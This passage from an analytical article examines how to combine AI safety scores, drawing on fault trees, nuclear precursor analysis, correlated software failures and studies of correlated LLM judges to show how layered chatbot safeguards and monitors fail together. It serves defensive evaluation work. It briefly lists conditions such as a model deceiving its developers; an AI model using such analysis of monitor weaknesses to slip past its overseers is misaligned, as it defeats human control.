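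The pipeline varies each item in four ways, such as paraphrasing it or asking the model to reconsider its answer, and also places it in a simulated workplace. Readers can switch between two totals. The average view uses the results from all these versions, while the worst-case view takes the lowest result for each item and averages those across items. Every model scores 15 to 37 points lower in the worst-case view.

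Switching from the average to the worst case can separate models that look identical. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B average 72.4 and 72.3, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 50.3, so Llama is much easier to push into a bad answer by changing the wording. Some of the drop may come from noise, which lowers any minimum, and some from the altered items. A human rater checked 96 of these items and found that 17% no longer tested the same harm as the original.

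Even in the "worst case" view, the overall score matches the plain average of the four risk scores rather than the lowest of them, so it can hide a weak category from a reader who chose this stricter setting expecting to see one. The developers xAI and Z.ai get 59.6 and 59.3 overall, but their lowest scores, both for manipulation, are 41.4 and 48.1. Taking the minimum across the four risks would put Z.ai ahead.

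The second control is a slider that sets the weight on capability in the geometric mean of safety and lack of capability. The mean includes capability because a bad answer from a more capable model can do more damage. If one model scores 88 for safety and 50 for capability, and another scores 72 and 15, the second ranks higher once the weight on capability exceeds about 0.27. With the slider at its maximum, the least capable model comes first whatever its safety score.

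### Who chooses the rule

If readers understand them, the two controls make visible a value judgement that a fixed formula would hide. In a survey of 21 users, 17 agreed that they could tell which view they were looking at, 14 that they understood how the choice could change a ranking, and 10 that they understood what the score does not represent. These are self-reports from a small convenience sample, and nobody tested whether the users were right.

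Freedom to choose is riskier when the chooser has a stake in the result. A statistical method called "benefit of the doubt" takes this freedom to its extreme by giving each country the weights that maximize its score. When Mariani and colleagues applied it to the Human Development Index, income got a weight of zero for at least three-quarters of countries. da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn that a rich country with a ruined environment could reach the top if the environment got a weight of zero, and they recommend limits on the weights. Similarly, the collapsed chatbot could score 0.90, the same as before the collapse, if refusal training got a weight of zero. If every axis had to carry a weight of at least 0.2, the chatbot's best possible score would still be 0.74.

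A public switch between scoring rules reduces the risk that a developer's choice of rule will mislead people, because anyone can compare the result with those from other rules. But a company can still advertise only the average, and a buyer who has already chosen a product can adjust the setting until that product scores highest. Whoever decides on deployment should therefore fix the rule before seeing the scores, and leave the switch available to readers who want to challenge that rule.

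An adjustable formula can also show when the choice of rule matters. A chatbot that scores 0.8 on all three safeguards beats the collapsed one at every exponent from 1 down to the minimum, so people who disagree about compensation can still agree on that ranking. The ranking of the committee's two chatbots depends on the exponent. The one with (0.9, 0.9, 0.45) ranks higher at exponents above about −0.4, and the one with (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) ranks higher below that. At the exponent where they tie, when one safeguard scores 0.9 and another 0.45, a point on the weaker is worth about 2.6 points on the stronger. The committee could settle its disagreement by asking whether the true figure is higher or lower than 2.6.

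## Whether every safeguard is needed or any one suffices

If every safeguard is needed, the evaluator multiplies their chances of holding to get the chance that all of them hold. If any one suffices, the evaluator multiplies their chances of failing to get the chance that all of them fail, as in layer of protection analysis. Both calculations assume that the safeguards fail independently, with no common cause.

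The table starts with three safeguards that each stop nine harmful requests in ten, and then weakens one of them.

| Score of the weakened safeguard | All needed: chance of holding | Any one suffices: chance of holding | Any one suffices: joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If any one safeguard suffices, losing one entirely lowers the share of harmful requests stopped from 99.9% to 99%. Out of a million harmful requests, 10,000 then get through instead of 1,000, so the harm is ten times as great. The loss is therefore small if the score measures requests stopped, but severe if it measures harm done.

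Losing a safeguard raises harm by a larger factor in the redundant system than in the all-needed one, where the chance of harm rises from 0.271 to 1, a factor of 3.7. In the redundant system, the loss multiplies harm by one divided by the lost safeguard's miss rate. Harm rises tenfold if that safeguard missed one request in ten, and a hundredfold if it missed one in a hundred. Losing the best safeguard therefore raises harm the most, even though the others still stop nearly everything.

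Multiplying the wrong quantities can make the safety score too low or too high. If three safeguards are redundant and one is lost, an evaluator who multiplies their scores reports 0, although the system still stops 99% of harmful requests. If all three are needed, an evaluator who multiplies their miss rates reports 0.99 after the same loss, although the system no longer provides any protection. The second error is more dangerous because a score of 0.99 gives people little reason to investigate.

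The arrangement also determines whether uneven safeguards are good or bad. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the example of two redundant defences, one that always fails and one that never does. Their average miss rate is 0.5, but together they stop every attack. Two defences that each fail half the time have the same average but let a quarter of attacks through. If both defences are needed, the even pair is better, because it holds a quarter of the time and the uneven pair never does. Rules that penalise imbalance, such as the geometric mean and the Mazziotta-Pareto index, therefore favour the wrong system when safeguards are redundant and the averages are equal.

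### A mixed system

Many systems combine the two arrangements. Suppose refusal training (A) and the output filter (B) both guard against dangerous chemistry, human review (C) alone guards against fraud, and every attacker tries both. The system then holds if A or B holds and C holds as well. With each at 0.9, the chance of that is

(1 − 0.1 × 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.891.

Without A, it falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Without C, it falls to 0.

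The rules that treat all safeguards alike give the same score whether A or C weakens. If either falls to 0.5 while the others stay at 0.9, the mean is 0.77, the product 0.405 and the minimum 0.5. But the system's actual chance of holding is 0.855 if A weakens and 0.495 if C does. A weighted mean could give human review more weight, but it would fall to zero without human review only if the other two safeguards had no weight.

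Engineers represent such arrangements with a fault tree, a diagram that puts the harm at the top and its causes below. They join the causes with an OR gate if any one is enough to produce the harm, and with an AND gate if all of them must occur together. They repeat this for each cause until they reach events whose probabilities they can estimate.

In the fault tree for the mixed system, the top event is that an attacker gets something harmful. This event is the output of an OR gate with two inputs, the failure of human review and an AND gate that combines the failures of refusal training and the filter. Because the tree tracks failures, safeguards that are all needed appear under an OR gate and redundant ones under an AND gate.

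Engineers then list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm. Here they are {C} and {A, B}. Any safeguard that forms a cut set by itself, as C does, is essential. The probabilities of the two cut sets are 0.1 and 0.01. Their sum includes the 0.001 chance that all three safeguards fail twice, so subtracting it once gives 0.109, the same as 1 − 0.891.

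The weakest-link argument can apply to a mixed system, but the links are the cut sets rather than the individual safeguards. An attacker who knows the scores and needs to cause only one kind of harm would choose fraud, where protection is 0.9, over chemistry, where it is 0.99.

### How much each safeguard matters

Two standard measures of how much a system depends on one of its parts are Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth. Birnbaum importance is the chance of harm when the part is known to have failed, minus the chance when it is known to work. Risk achievement worth is the chance of harm when the part is known to have failed, divided by the chance in the system's normal state.

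In the mixed system, the chance of harm is 0.19 if A has failed and 0.10 if A is certain to work. A's Birnbaum importance is the difference, 0.09. Its risk achievement worth is 0.19 divided by the system's overall chance of harm, 0.109, or about 1.7. The table gives both measures for all three arrangements, with each safeguard having a 0.9 chance of working.

| Arrangement | Safeguard | Normal chance of harm | Chance without it | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth |
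|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | Any | 0.271 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.7 |
| Any one suffices | Any | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Mixed | A or B | 0.109 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| Mixed | C | 0.109 | 1 | 0.99 | 9.2 |

Within the mixed system, human review ranks first on both measures. Across systems, the two rankings can differ. A safeguard in the redundant system has the lowest Birnbaum importance in the table but the highest risk achievement worth, because losing it makes harm ten times as likely but adds little to the chance of harm in absolute terms. An evaluator who reports only one of the measures is therefore choosing to compare safeguards by either absolute or relative change in risk.

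Birnbaum importance also gives the effect of a safeguard's partial failure. If the safeguards are independent, the system's chance of holding falls linearly as one safeguard weakens, by the importance multiplied by the drop in that safeguard's score. When C falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the system's chance of holding falls by 0.99 × 0.4, or 0.396, from 0.891 to 0.495. The same drop in A lowers it by 0.09 × 0.4, or 0.036.

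The importance cannot exceed 1, so when a safeguard weakens, the system never loses more points than the safeguard does. It never loses a larger fraction of its protection either, because it keeps any protection that doesn't depend on that safeguard. Every arrangement of independent safeguards, including the one where all are needed, therefore degrades gracefully on both scales against a single attempt. A disproportionate loss requires something else, such as many attempts or one event that weakens several safeguards together.

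A safeguard's importance depends on how well the others work. Refusal training has a Birnbaum importance of 0.09 when the filter works nine times in ten, but 0.9 if the filter stops working. A ranking of safeguards made while the system was intact can therefore be out of date as soon as one fails.

### Repeated attempts

Even with a small miss rate, at least one attempt will probably get through if people try often enough. If each attempt gets through with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. The table applies this formula to the three redundant safeguards.

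| Attempts | All three at 0.9 | One at 0.5 | One lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39.4% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.3% | More than 99.9% |

Over 100 attempts, losing one of the three safeguards raises the chance of at least one failure from 10% to 63%. Keeping all three but making 1,000 attempts would raise it by almost exactly as much.

With enough attempts, the system fails the test for graceful degradation. A safeguard that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 keeps 56% of its strength. Over 100 attempts, the chance that nothing gets through falls from 90.5% to 60.6%, so the system keeps 67% of its protection and still passes. Over 1,000 attempts, that chance falls from 36.8% to 0.7%, so the system keeps only 2% of its protection and fails.

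The right measure depends on the harm. If a single success would be catastrophic, the measure should be the chance of at least one success. If each success does limited damage, the expected number of successes is more useful, and losing the safeguard multiplies that number by ten however many attempts there are.

### More attackers, and attackers who learn

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the same formula to ask how computer defences would hold up if AI multiplied the number of attacks. With n redundant defences that each fail with probability p, the chance L of at least one breach in N attempts is

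L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

When both L and pⁿ are small, the defences can face about L/pⁿ attempts at a given level of risk. Each extra defence multiplies that number by 1/p, so a few more defences can offset a large increase in attacks. In one of Lohn's examples, ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time have a 0.1% chance of being breached in five attempts. The formula implies that 27 such defences would keep the risk at that level against five million attempts.

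The same relationship applies when a defence fails. Losing one of those weak defences is equivalent to facing 2.3 times as many attacks, and losing one that misses only 1% of attacks is equivalent to facing 100 times as many.

These figures apply only if attempts are independent. Lohn points out that today's worms and botnets mostly repeat one technique, so a target that withstands the first attempt will usually withstand the rest. Similarly, sending a chatbot the same request a thousand times may amount to little more than one attempt. Lohn worries that AI could supply large numbers of really different attacks.

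Attackers who learn from their failures change the calculation again. In Lohn's extreme case, each defence stops the first attempt but the attacker then knows how to beat it, so n defences fall after 2n attempts. A milder version assumes that an attacker has to find a way past each defence by trial and error, and that a defence stays broken once someone has beaten it. The average number of failed attempts is then

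n × (1 − p)/p.

If three defences each fail one time in ten, an attacker who doesn't learn would fail 999 times on average before getting past all three at once. An attacker who learns how to get past each defence separately would fail only 27 times on average, because the effort required by each defence adds up instead of multiplying. Removing one defence lowers this attacker's average from 27 to 18, which is a proportional loss of one third, but from a much lower level of protection.

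Defences of this kind mainly give the defender time to notice the attacker. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences that each take an average of 20 attempts to break. If the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, and removes the attacker and repairs the defences after each detection, the chance of at least one breach is less than 5%.

By Lohn's formula, removing one defence from this example raises the chance of a breach from about 4% to 11%, and removing five raises it to 99.7%. If all 15 defences stay but the detection rate halves to 2.5%, a breach is practically certain. The defences are redundant, but they all depend on detection, and halving the detection rate raises the chance of a breach more than removing a third of the defences does.

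Lohn describes the models as simplifications. They assume, for example, that attackers do not share what they learn, because defenders might overhear and fix the weakness. That assumption is doubtful for chatbots, since users can publish a successful phrasing for others to copy. If attackers shared what they learned, 100,000 of them would behave more like one attacker with a very large number of attempts.

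### Near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have for decades measured events in which some safeguards fail and others hold. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme mainly aimed to estimate the risk from all operating plants over a given period, not to rate individual plants. It still runs, and released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June.

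The programme's analysts use a risk model of each plant rather than averaging the scores of its safety systems. The model is built from fault trees and from event trees, which trace what could follow a given fault. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) explains that when a plant reports a serious problem, analysts change the model to match what inspectors found. They set a broken pump's failure probability to 1 and raise the probability for a deteriorated one. They then recalculate the chance of damage to the reactor core, consider whether the crew could have recovered, and test the assumptions that matter most.

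If the plant ran for some time with degraded equipment but nothing set off an accident, the analysts report how much the probability of core damage increased over that period. If an event that could start an accident did occur, such as a loss of outside power, they treat that event as certain and report the probability that it would have led to core damage. An event is generally classed as a precursor if either figure is at least one in a million, although the threshold can be higher for events that begin with a reactor trip. It is a significant precursor if the figure is at least one in a thousand.

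Analysts also look for faults that overlapped in time. In one of the NRC's examples, an emergency generator fails a monthly test and is found to have been unusable since the previous test. For five days of that month, the other generator was out of service for maintenance. Assessing each outage separately would miss the five days when neither generator was available.

The same thing could happen to a chatbot that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and has two redundant safeguards, refusal training and a filter, each with a miss rate of 0.1. Normally, ten requests a day get through. Suppose a new phrasing raises the miss rate of refusal training to 0.55 for 30 days, and the filter is switched off for five of them. Then 55 requests a day get through while the filter is on, and 550 a day while it is off. The five days without the filter account for 2,750 of the month's 4,125 failures, or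 two-thirds. The filter's average score for the month would still be 0.75.

A few events also account for most of the total risk at real plants. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the combined risk.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

In February 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found cracks in nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking coolant had corroded a cavity through the steel around one nozzle, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold the reactor's pressure over about 16.5 square inches. Two more problems emerged that autumn. Loose paint and debris could have clogged the emergency sump, where spilled coolant collects so that pumps can send it back to the reactor. Debris in that coolant could also have destroyed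 the high-pressure pumps.

Like the mixed system, the plant had redundant parts that all depended on a shared one. It had two independent trains of emergency cooling equipment, but after a leak both eventually had to draw water from the same sump.

NRC's *Davis-Besse Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles* (2005) analysed a year in which all three problems existed together. With the plant as found, the probability of core damage was 0.0062, compared with 0.000063 normally. NRC published the increase as 0.006, or about one in 170. The risk rose almost a hundredfold, but the chance of avoiding core damage that year fell only from 99.99% to 99.4%.

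One cut set accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The analysts put the chance of a large leak during the year at 2.6%, compared with about five in a million for a sound vessel. They gave the sump a 0.2 chance of clogging after such a leak, and put the chance that cooling would then fail at 0.8. The product is

0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0042.

The NRC also ran the model with the damaged lid but with the sump or the pumps restored to their earlier failure rates. The table gives the increase in the probability of core damage in each case.

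| With the damaged lid | Pumps at normal failure rate | Pumps certain to fail after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sump at its historic failure rate | 0.0006 | 0.002 |
| Sump with debris | 0.005 | 0.006 |

With a sound lid, the debris alone would have added 0.000001 and the pump fault alone 0.000003. The three separate increases add up to about 0.0006, a tenth of the combined figure. The combined figure is larger because the sump and the pumps matter mainly after a leak, and the damaged lid made a leak far more likely. The sump and the pumps had little effect on each other. Failed pumps add roughly 0.001 in either row of the table, because they lead to core damage through a different cut set, in which there is a medium-sized leak and the operators don't cool the plant quickly enough.

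Part of the gap between the rows comes from revised estimates rather than the debris. The historic failure rate for the sump, 0.00005, was much lower than later research supported. With newer estimates for a sump without the extra debris, and with the pumps failed, the increase would have been 0.002 to 0.004. The debris therefore contributed about 0.002 to 0.004 of the final 0.006, still thousands of times its effect on a plant with a sound lid.

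A separate NRC process rates each deficiency individually, by colour. It rated the lid Red, the sump Yellow and the pumps White, in descending order of severity. An evaluator who took the worst rating would have reported Red, which covers every increase in risk of at least 0.0001. The combined increase was 60 times that minimum. Reyes (2005) writes in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a staff report to the Commission, that Davis-Besse was a significant precursor because the faults coincided. The lid alone fell short of the 0.001 threshold for a significant precursor, on NRC's best estimate.

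The 0.006 figure is uncertain. NRC relied on expert judgement to estimate the state of the lid a year before the corrosion was discovered. It had no established probability distributions for the most important inputs, so it varied the assumptions instead. Different assumptions about leaks moved the result between roughly 0.002 and 0.03, and the analysts considered the sump's behaviour the largest source of uncertainty. Every realistic version that included all three faults still gave a result above 0.001.

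Before 2002, the sump had attracted little attention. A major reactor safety study in 1975 put the chance of a blockage at one in a million, with hardly any explanation, and found that changing this number by a factor of 100 had no effect on its results. NRC's standardised risk model of Davis-Besse, using the historic failure rate, ranked the sump only 70th by risk increase ratio, another name for risk achievement worth. By the time of the 2005 analysis, NRC estimated a 0.6 chance that the sump would fail after a large leak from the coolant pipes, even without the extra debris. Because large leaks were so rare, that revision and smaller ones for other accidents raised the estimated risk of the intact plant by only about 10%. But once the lid had corroded, sump failure was part of the most likely route to core damage.

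## Whether the safeguards fail together

Two redundant safeguards that each miss one harmful request in ten could together miss anywhere from none to one in ten, depending on how often they miss the same requests. This overlap can't be calculated from their separate scores, so most of the calculations so far have assumed that the safeguards fail independently.

### What the scores alone can settle

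Suppose a system has three safeguards, each the only defence against one kind of attack, and 100 attackers each try all three kinds. Each safeguard stops 90 attackers. If each safeguard lets a different ten through, 30 attackers succeed and the system holds against the other 70. If the same ten get past all three safeguards, the system holds against 90. If the failures are independent, it holds against about 73.

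Whatever the pattern of failures, the result lies between 70, the bounded sum, and 90, the minimum. These bounds are called the Fréchet limits. The system is at the lower limit when no attacker beats more than one safeguard, and at the upper limit when everyone who beats any safeguard also beats the weakest. So when every safeguard is needed and each score is the chance that a safeguard holds, the bounded sum, the product and the minimum correspond to three different assumptions about how failures coincide. The table gives the results for three safeguards at 0.9, with the joint miss rate of three redundant safeguards for comparison.

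| How the failures coincide | All needed: chance of holding | Any one suffices: joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.7 | 0 |
| As often as independence implies | 0.729 | 0.001 |
| As often as possible | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Taking the minimum is the most optimistic of the three rules here, despite its reputation for caution. Assuming independence is fairly safe if every safeguard is needed, because the true chance that they all hold can be at most 0.029 lower than the estimate. But if any one safeguard is enough, the same assumption can understate the chance of harm by a factor of 100.

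The effect of a partial collapse also depends on how often the safeguards are assumed to fail together. If all three safeguards are needed and refusal training loses half its strength, the system loses half its protection when failures are independent or coincide as often as possible, but 64% of it when they never coincide.

When the failures of redundant safeguards coincide as far as possible, every request that gets past the best safeguard also gets past the others, so the joint miss rate equals the lowest single miss rate. This is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule. With miss rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.05, and it stays there even if the two weaker safeguards stop working. If the best one deteriorates from 0.05 to 0.5, the joint miss rate rises to 0.1, because the second-best safeguard now sets it. If protection doesn't change when a safeguard is removed, that can mean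 the safeguard was adding nothing, rather than that the combination is robust.

### The beta factor

Engineers usually model coinciding failures with a common cause, meaning one event or shared component that makes several safeguards fail at once. Suppose this happens on a share c of harmful requests. On the rest, each safeguard fails independently with probability q. The miss rate of a single safeguard is then

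p = c + (1 − c)q,

and the joint miss rate of k redundant safeguards is

c + (1 − c)qᵏ.

The beta factor is c/p, the share of a safeguard's misses that come from the common cause. As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the joint miss rate never falls below c.

For three safeguards that each miss one request in ten, a beta factor of 0.1 gives a joint miss rate of 0.0107, more than ten times the 0.001 that independence implies. Adding a fourth such safeguard would lower the rate only to 0.0101. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who use this model for AI auditors, report that the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives expected beta factors of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of diverse design. Even at 0.05, the joint miss rate for three safeguards would be about six times the independent figure.

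Losing a single safeguard matters less when the safeguards share a common cause of failure. With a beta factor of 0.1, losing one of the three raises the joint miss rate by 69%, whereas under independence it would rise tenfold. If refusal training instead falls from 0.9 to 0.5 for a reason that doesn't affect the other two, the joint miss rate rises by 31%.

But suppose the common cause becomes twice as frequent, perhaps because users discover a language that none of the safeguards handles well. Each score falls only from 0.9 to 0.891, yet the joint miss rate nearly doubles. A small drop in every score at once can therefore be worse than a large drop in one, and an evaluator who looks for the biggest fall in a single score would overlook it.

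### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having separate people write several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor. In 1984, the researchers ran every version on a million random test cases and compared their results with a trusted reference program's.

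Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 127 expected from their separate failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some pairs reached the Fréchet limit. One Virginia version failed 323 times, and one Irvine version failed in all of those cases. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about 0.3 times. Used as redundant safeguards, the two would have failed as often as the Virginia version alone. But of the 90 pairs with one version from each university in which each version failed at least once, 54 never failed together.

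Many of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the middle point of the calculation can be either at the end or between the others. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others had made.

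The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year of outside programming experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless. Now that language models can write code at little cost, people have started generating many versions from one specification, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Ghanem and Al-Bander expect systems built on the same language model to fail together more than the students' programs did, because they share components from the start.

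### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Safeguards can fail together without sharing any component. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this with the difficulty of an input, which they define as the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Call it θ. If two programmers work independently, the chance that both programs fail on a given input is θ². The chance that both fail on an input chosen at random is the average of θ², and

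average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, the probability that both safeguards fail would be only the square of the average difficulty. The actual probability is higher by the variance of the difficulty, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 0.4 chance of tails under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25.

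The effect can be much larger for safeguards. Suppose nine-tenths of harmful requests are easy to stop and each safeguard misses 5% of them, while the other tenth are hard and each safeguard misses 55%. Each safeguard then misses 10% overall. Even if the safeguards fail independently on any particular request, two together miss 3.25% of all requests, compared with the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates. Three miss 1.7%, compared with 0.1%. Nearly all the requests that get past all three are hard ones.

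The harm from a partial collapse therefore depends on which requests the weakened safeguard starts to miss. If refusal training begins to miss 10% of the easy requests, up from 5%, its score falls from 0.9 to 0.855 and the joint miss rate rises by less than 1%. If it begins to miss all the hard requests instead, its score also falls to 0.855, but the joint miss rate rises by 81%. Any formula that uses only the three scores would give the same result in both cases.

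Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficult inputs are, so they assumed a distribution. In one example, no input makes more than a tenth of programs fail, 99% of inputs cause no failures, and the average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under the assumed distribution it takes 17.

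Repairing safeguards may also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. Developers who fix three filters using the same list of known attacks could face the same trade-off. Each filter would improve on the listed attacks, but all three might still miss the same unlisted ones.

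### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far this problem affects alignment techniques, methods of training or designing AI systems so that they do not cause harm. If ten techniques each had a 0.1 probability of failing, the probability that all ten failed would be one in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 0.1 if they were perfectly correlated. To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai judge seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them.

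Three of the techniques fit easily into current methods of training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI system's ratings, and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- a sudden or extreme increase in capability
- a model that starts deceiving its developers early in training
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave more widely
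- tasks that are as hard to check as to perform
- a model that generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way

Other combinations seemed less likely to fail together, such as AI debate and representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers alter the activity inside a model that is associated with a concept such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. It threatens six of the seven techniques, all except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

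These are the authors' judgements, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their table and text are inconsistent in places. For example, they mark iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly splits hard tasks into parts for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but describe it as possibly prone to both in the text. A shared weakness means that two techniques could fail together, but it doesn't show how often they would.

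They think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing techniques, and this argument doesn't need exact probabilities. Suppose a developer has one safeguard that misses 10% of harmful requests. Adding a second that misses the same requests doesn't reduce the harm, while adding one that misses half of all harmful requests, independently of the first, halves it.

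### Nine judges

AI developers often use language models to judge the output of other models, and several judges may vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel gains from having more judges. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people per item.

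If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

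All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. For redundant safeguards, the number of items that every judge misses matters more than the number of votes, since harm gets through only if every safeguard misses it. If one correct judge had been enough, the panel would have missed 5.1% of items, about as many as 2.6 independent judges of similar accuracy. The best judge alone missed 28%, so correlated safeguards can still be well worth having, even though multiplying their miss rates greatly exaggerates their value.

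Using models from different developers did little to reduce the correlation, which averaged 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different ones. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent ones. Using different models did help somewhat in that comparison. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training.

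Kohli also tested whether hard items explained the shortfall. Assuming that every judge did worse on items the human annotators disagreed about explained only 7% of it, or 14% when the items were divided more finely. This is weak evidence against Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, because an item can be easy for people and hard for every language model. The tasks also weren't safety tests, and the panel included models as old as GPT-4o. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports on two automated judges that each missed 10.5% of the agent actions they should have blocked. Both missed 5.2% of the actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

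### Why pairs are not enough

The correlation between two safeguards doesn't show what a third would add. Ghanem and Al-Bander, whose comparison of 64 audit profiles uses the beta-factor model, demonstrate this with reviewers who each miss 10% of faults. They take a correlation of 0.44 from Kohli's finding of roughly two votes among nine judges. For two reviewers with miss rate p and correlation r, the chance that both miss a fault is

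p² + r × p(1 − p),

which comes to 4.9%. A common cause could produce this figure, and so could faults that vary in difficulty. The two explanations agree about pairs but diverge for larger panels.

| Reviewers | Independent | Common cause | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Under the common-cause model, 4.6% of faults escape every reviewer, however many there are. If faults instead vary in difficulty, no fault is certain to escape, and enough reviewers would catch nearly all of them. The data on pairs of reviewers fit any share of undetectable faults from zero to 4.6%, so distinguishing the possibilities requires data from panels of three or more.

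How much a lost reviewer matters depends on whether and why reviewers fail together. When a panel shrinks from three to two, the joint miss rate rises by 6% if the failures share a cause, by 54% if difficulty varies, and tenfold if the reviewers fail independently. The reason also affects which reviewers to choose. If the common-cause model is right, two reviewers who fail independently would miss 1% of faults, which no number of correlated reviewers could match.

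The 4.6% is an upper limit, not an estimate. It corresponds to a beta factor of 0.46, about ten times the top of the range IEC 61508 gives for diverse electronics. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the comparison as only indicative, because Kohli's judges were not auditing anything.

### When one failure causes another

A safeguard can also fail because another has failed. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts in one layer of a system and spreads to others. In a chatbot, this could happen if a failing filter gave human reviewers more work than they could handle. The figures in the following examples are invented.

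Suppose a filter and a team of reviewers guard against the same harm. Out of 1,000 harmful answers a day, the filter stops 900. The other 100 go into the reviewers' queue with 100 harmless answers. The reviewers can read 200 answers a day and catch 90% of the harmful ones they read, so ten get through. Now suppose the filter's score falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The queue then holds 550 harmful answers and 100 harmless ones. The reviewers can still read only 200, so they pick 200 at random and catch about 152 harmful ones. If unread answers go out at the end of the day, about 398 harmful ones get through.

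An evaluator who multiplied the filter's new miss rate by the reviewers' old one would expect 55 harmful answers a day to get through. The filter's miss rate rose 5.5 times, but the harm rose 40 times. The size of the increase depends heavily on what happens to answers the reviewers don't read. If those stayed blocked, only about 17 harmful answers would get through each day, but most of the harmless ones would be held back too.

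When both safeguards are needed, overload can push protection below the product of their scores. Suppose only the filter guards against dangerous chemistry and only the reviewers guard against fraud. The reviewers must also investigate every dangerous chemistry answer that reaches a user, though by then it is too late to prevent the harm. They can handle 1,000 items a day. Normally, the filter lets through 100 of 1,000 dangerous chemistry answers, and the reviewers have time to investigate these and check all 900 suspected frauds. If the filter's score falls from 0.9 to 0.45, it lets through 550 answers, and the reviewers' workload rises to 1,450 items. If they choose items at random, they reach 69% of the suspected frauds, and their score against fraud falls from 0.9 to 0.62.

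The table shows the chance that both safeguards hold against someone who tries both kinds of harm, assuming the two attempts are otherwise independent.

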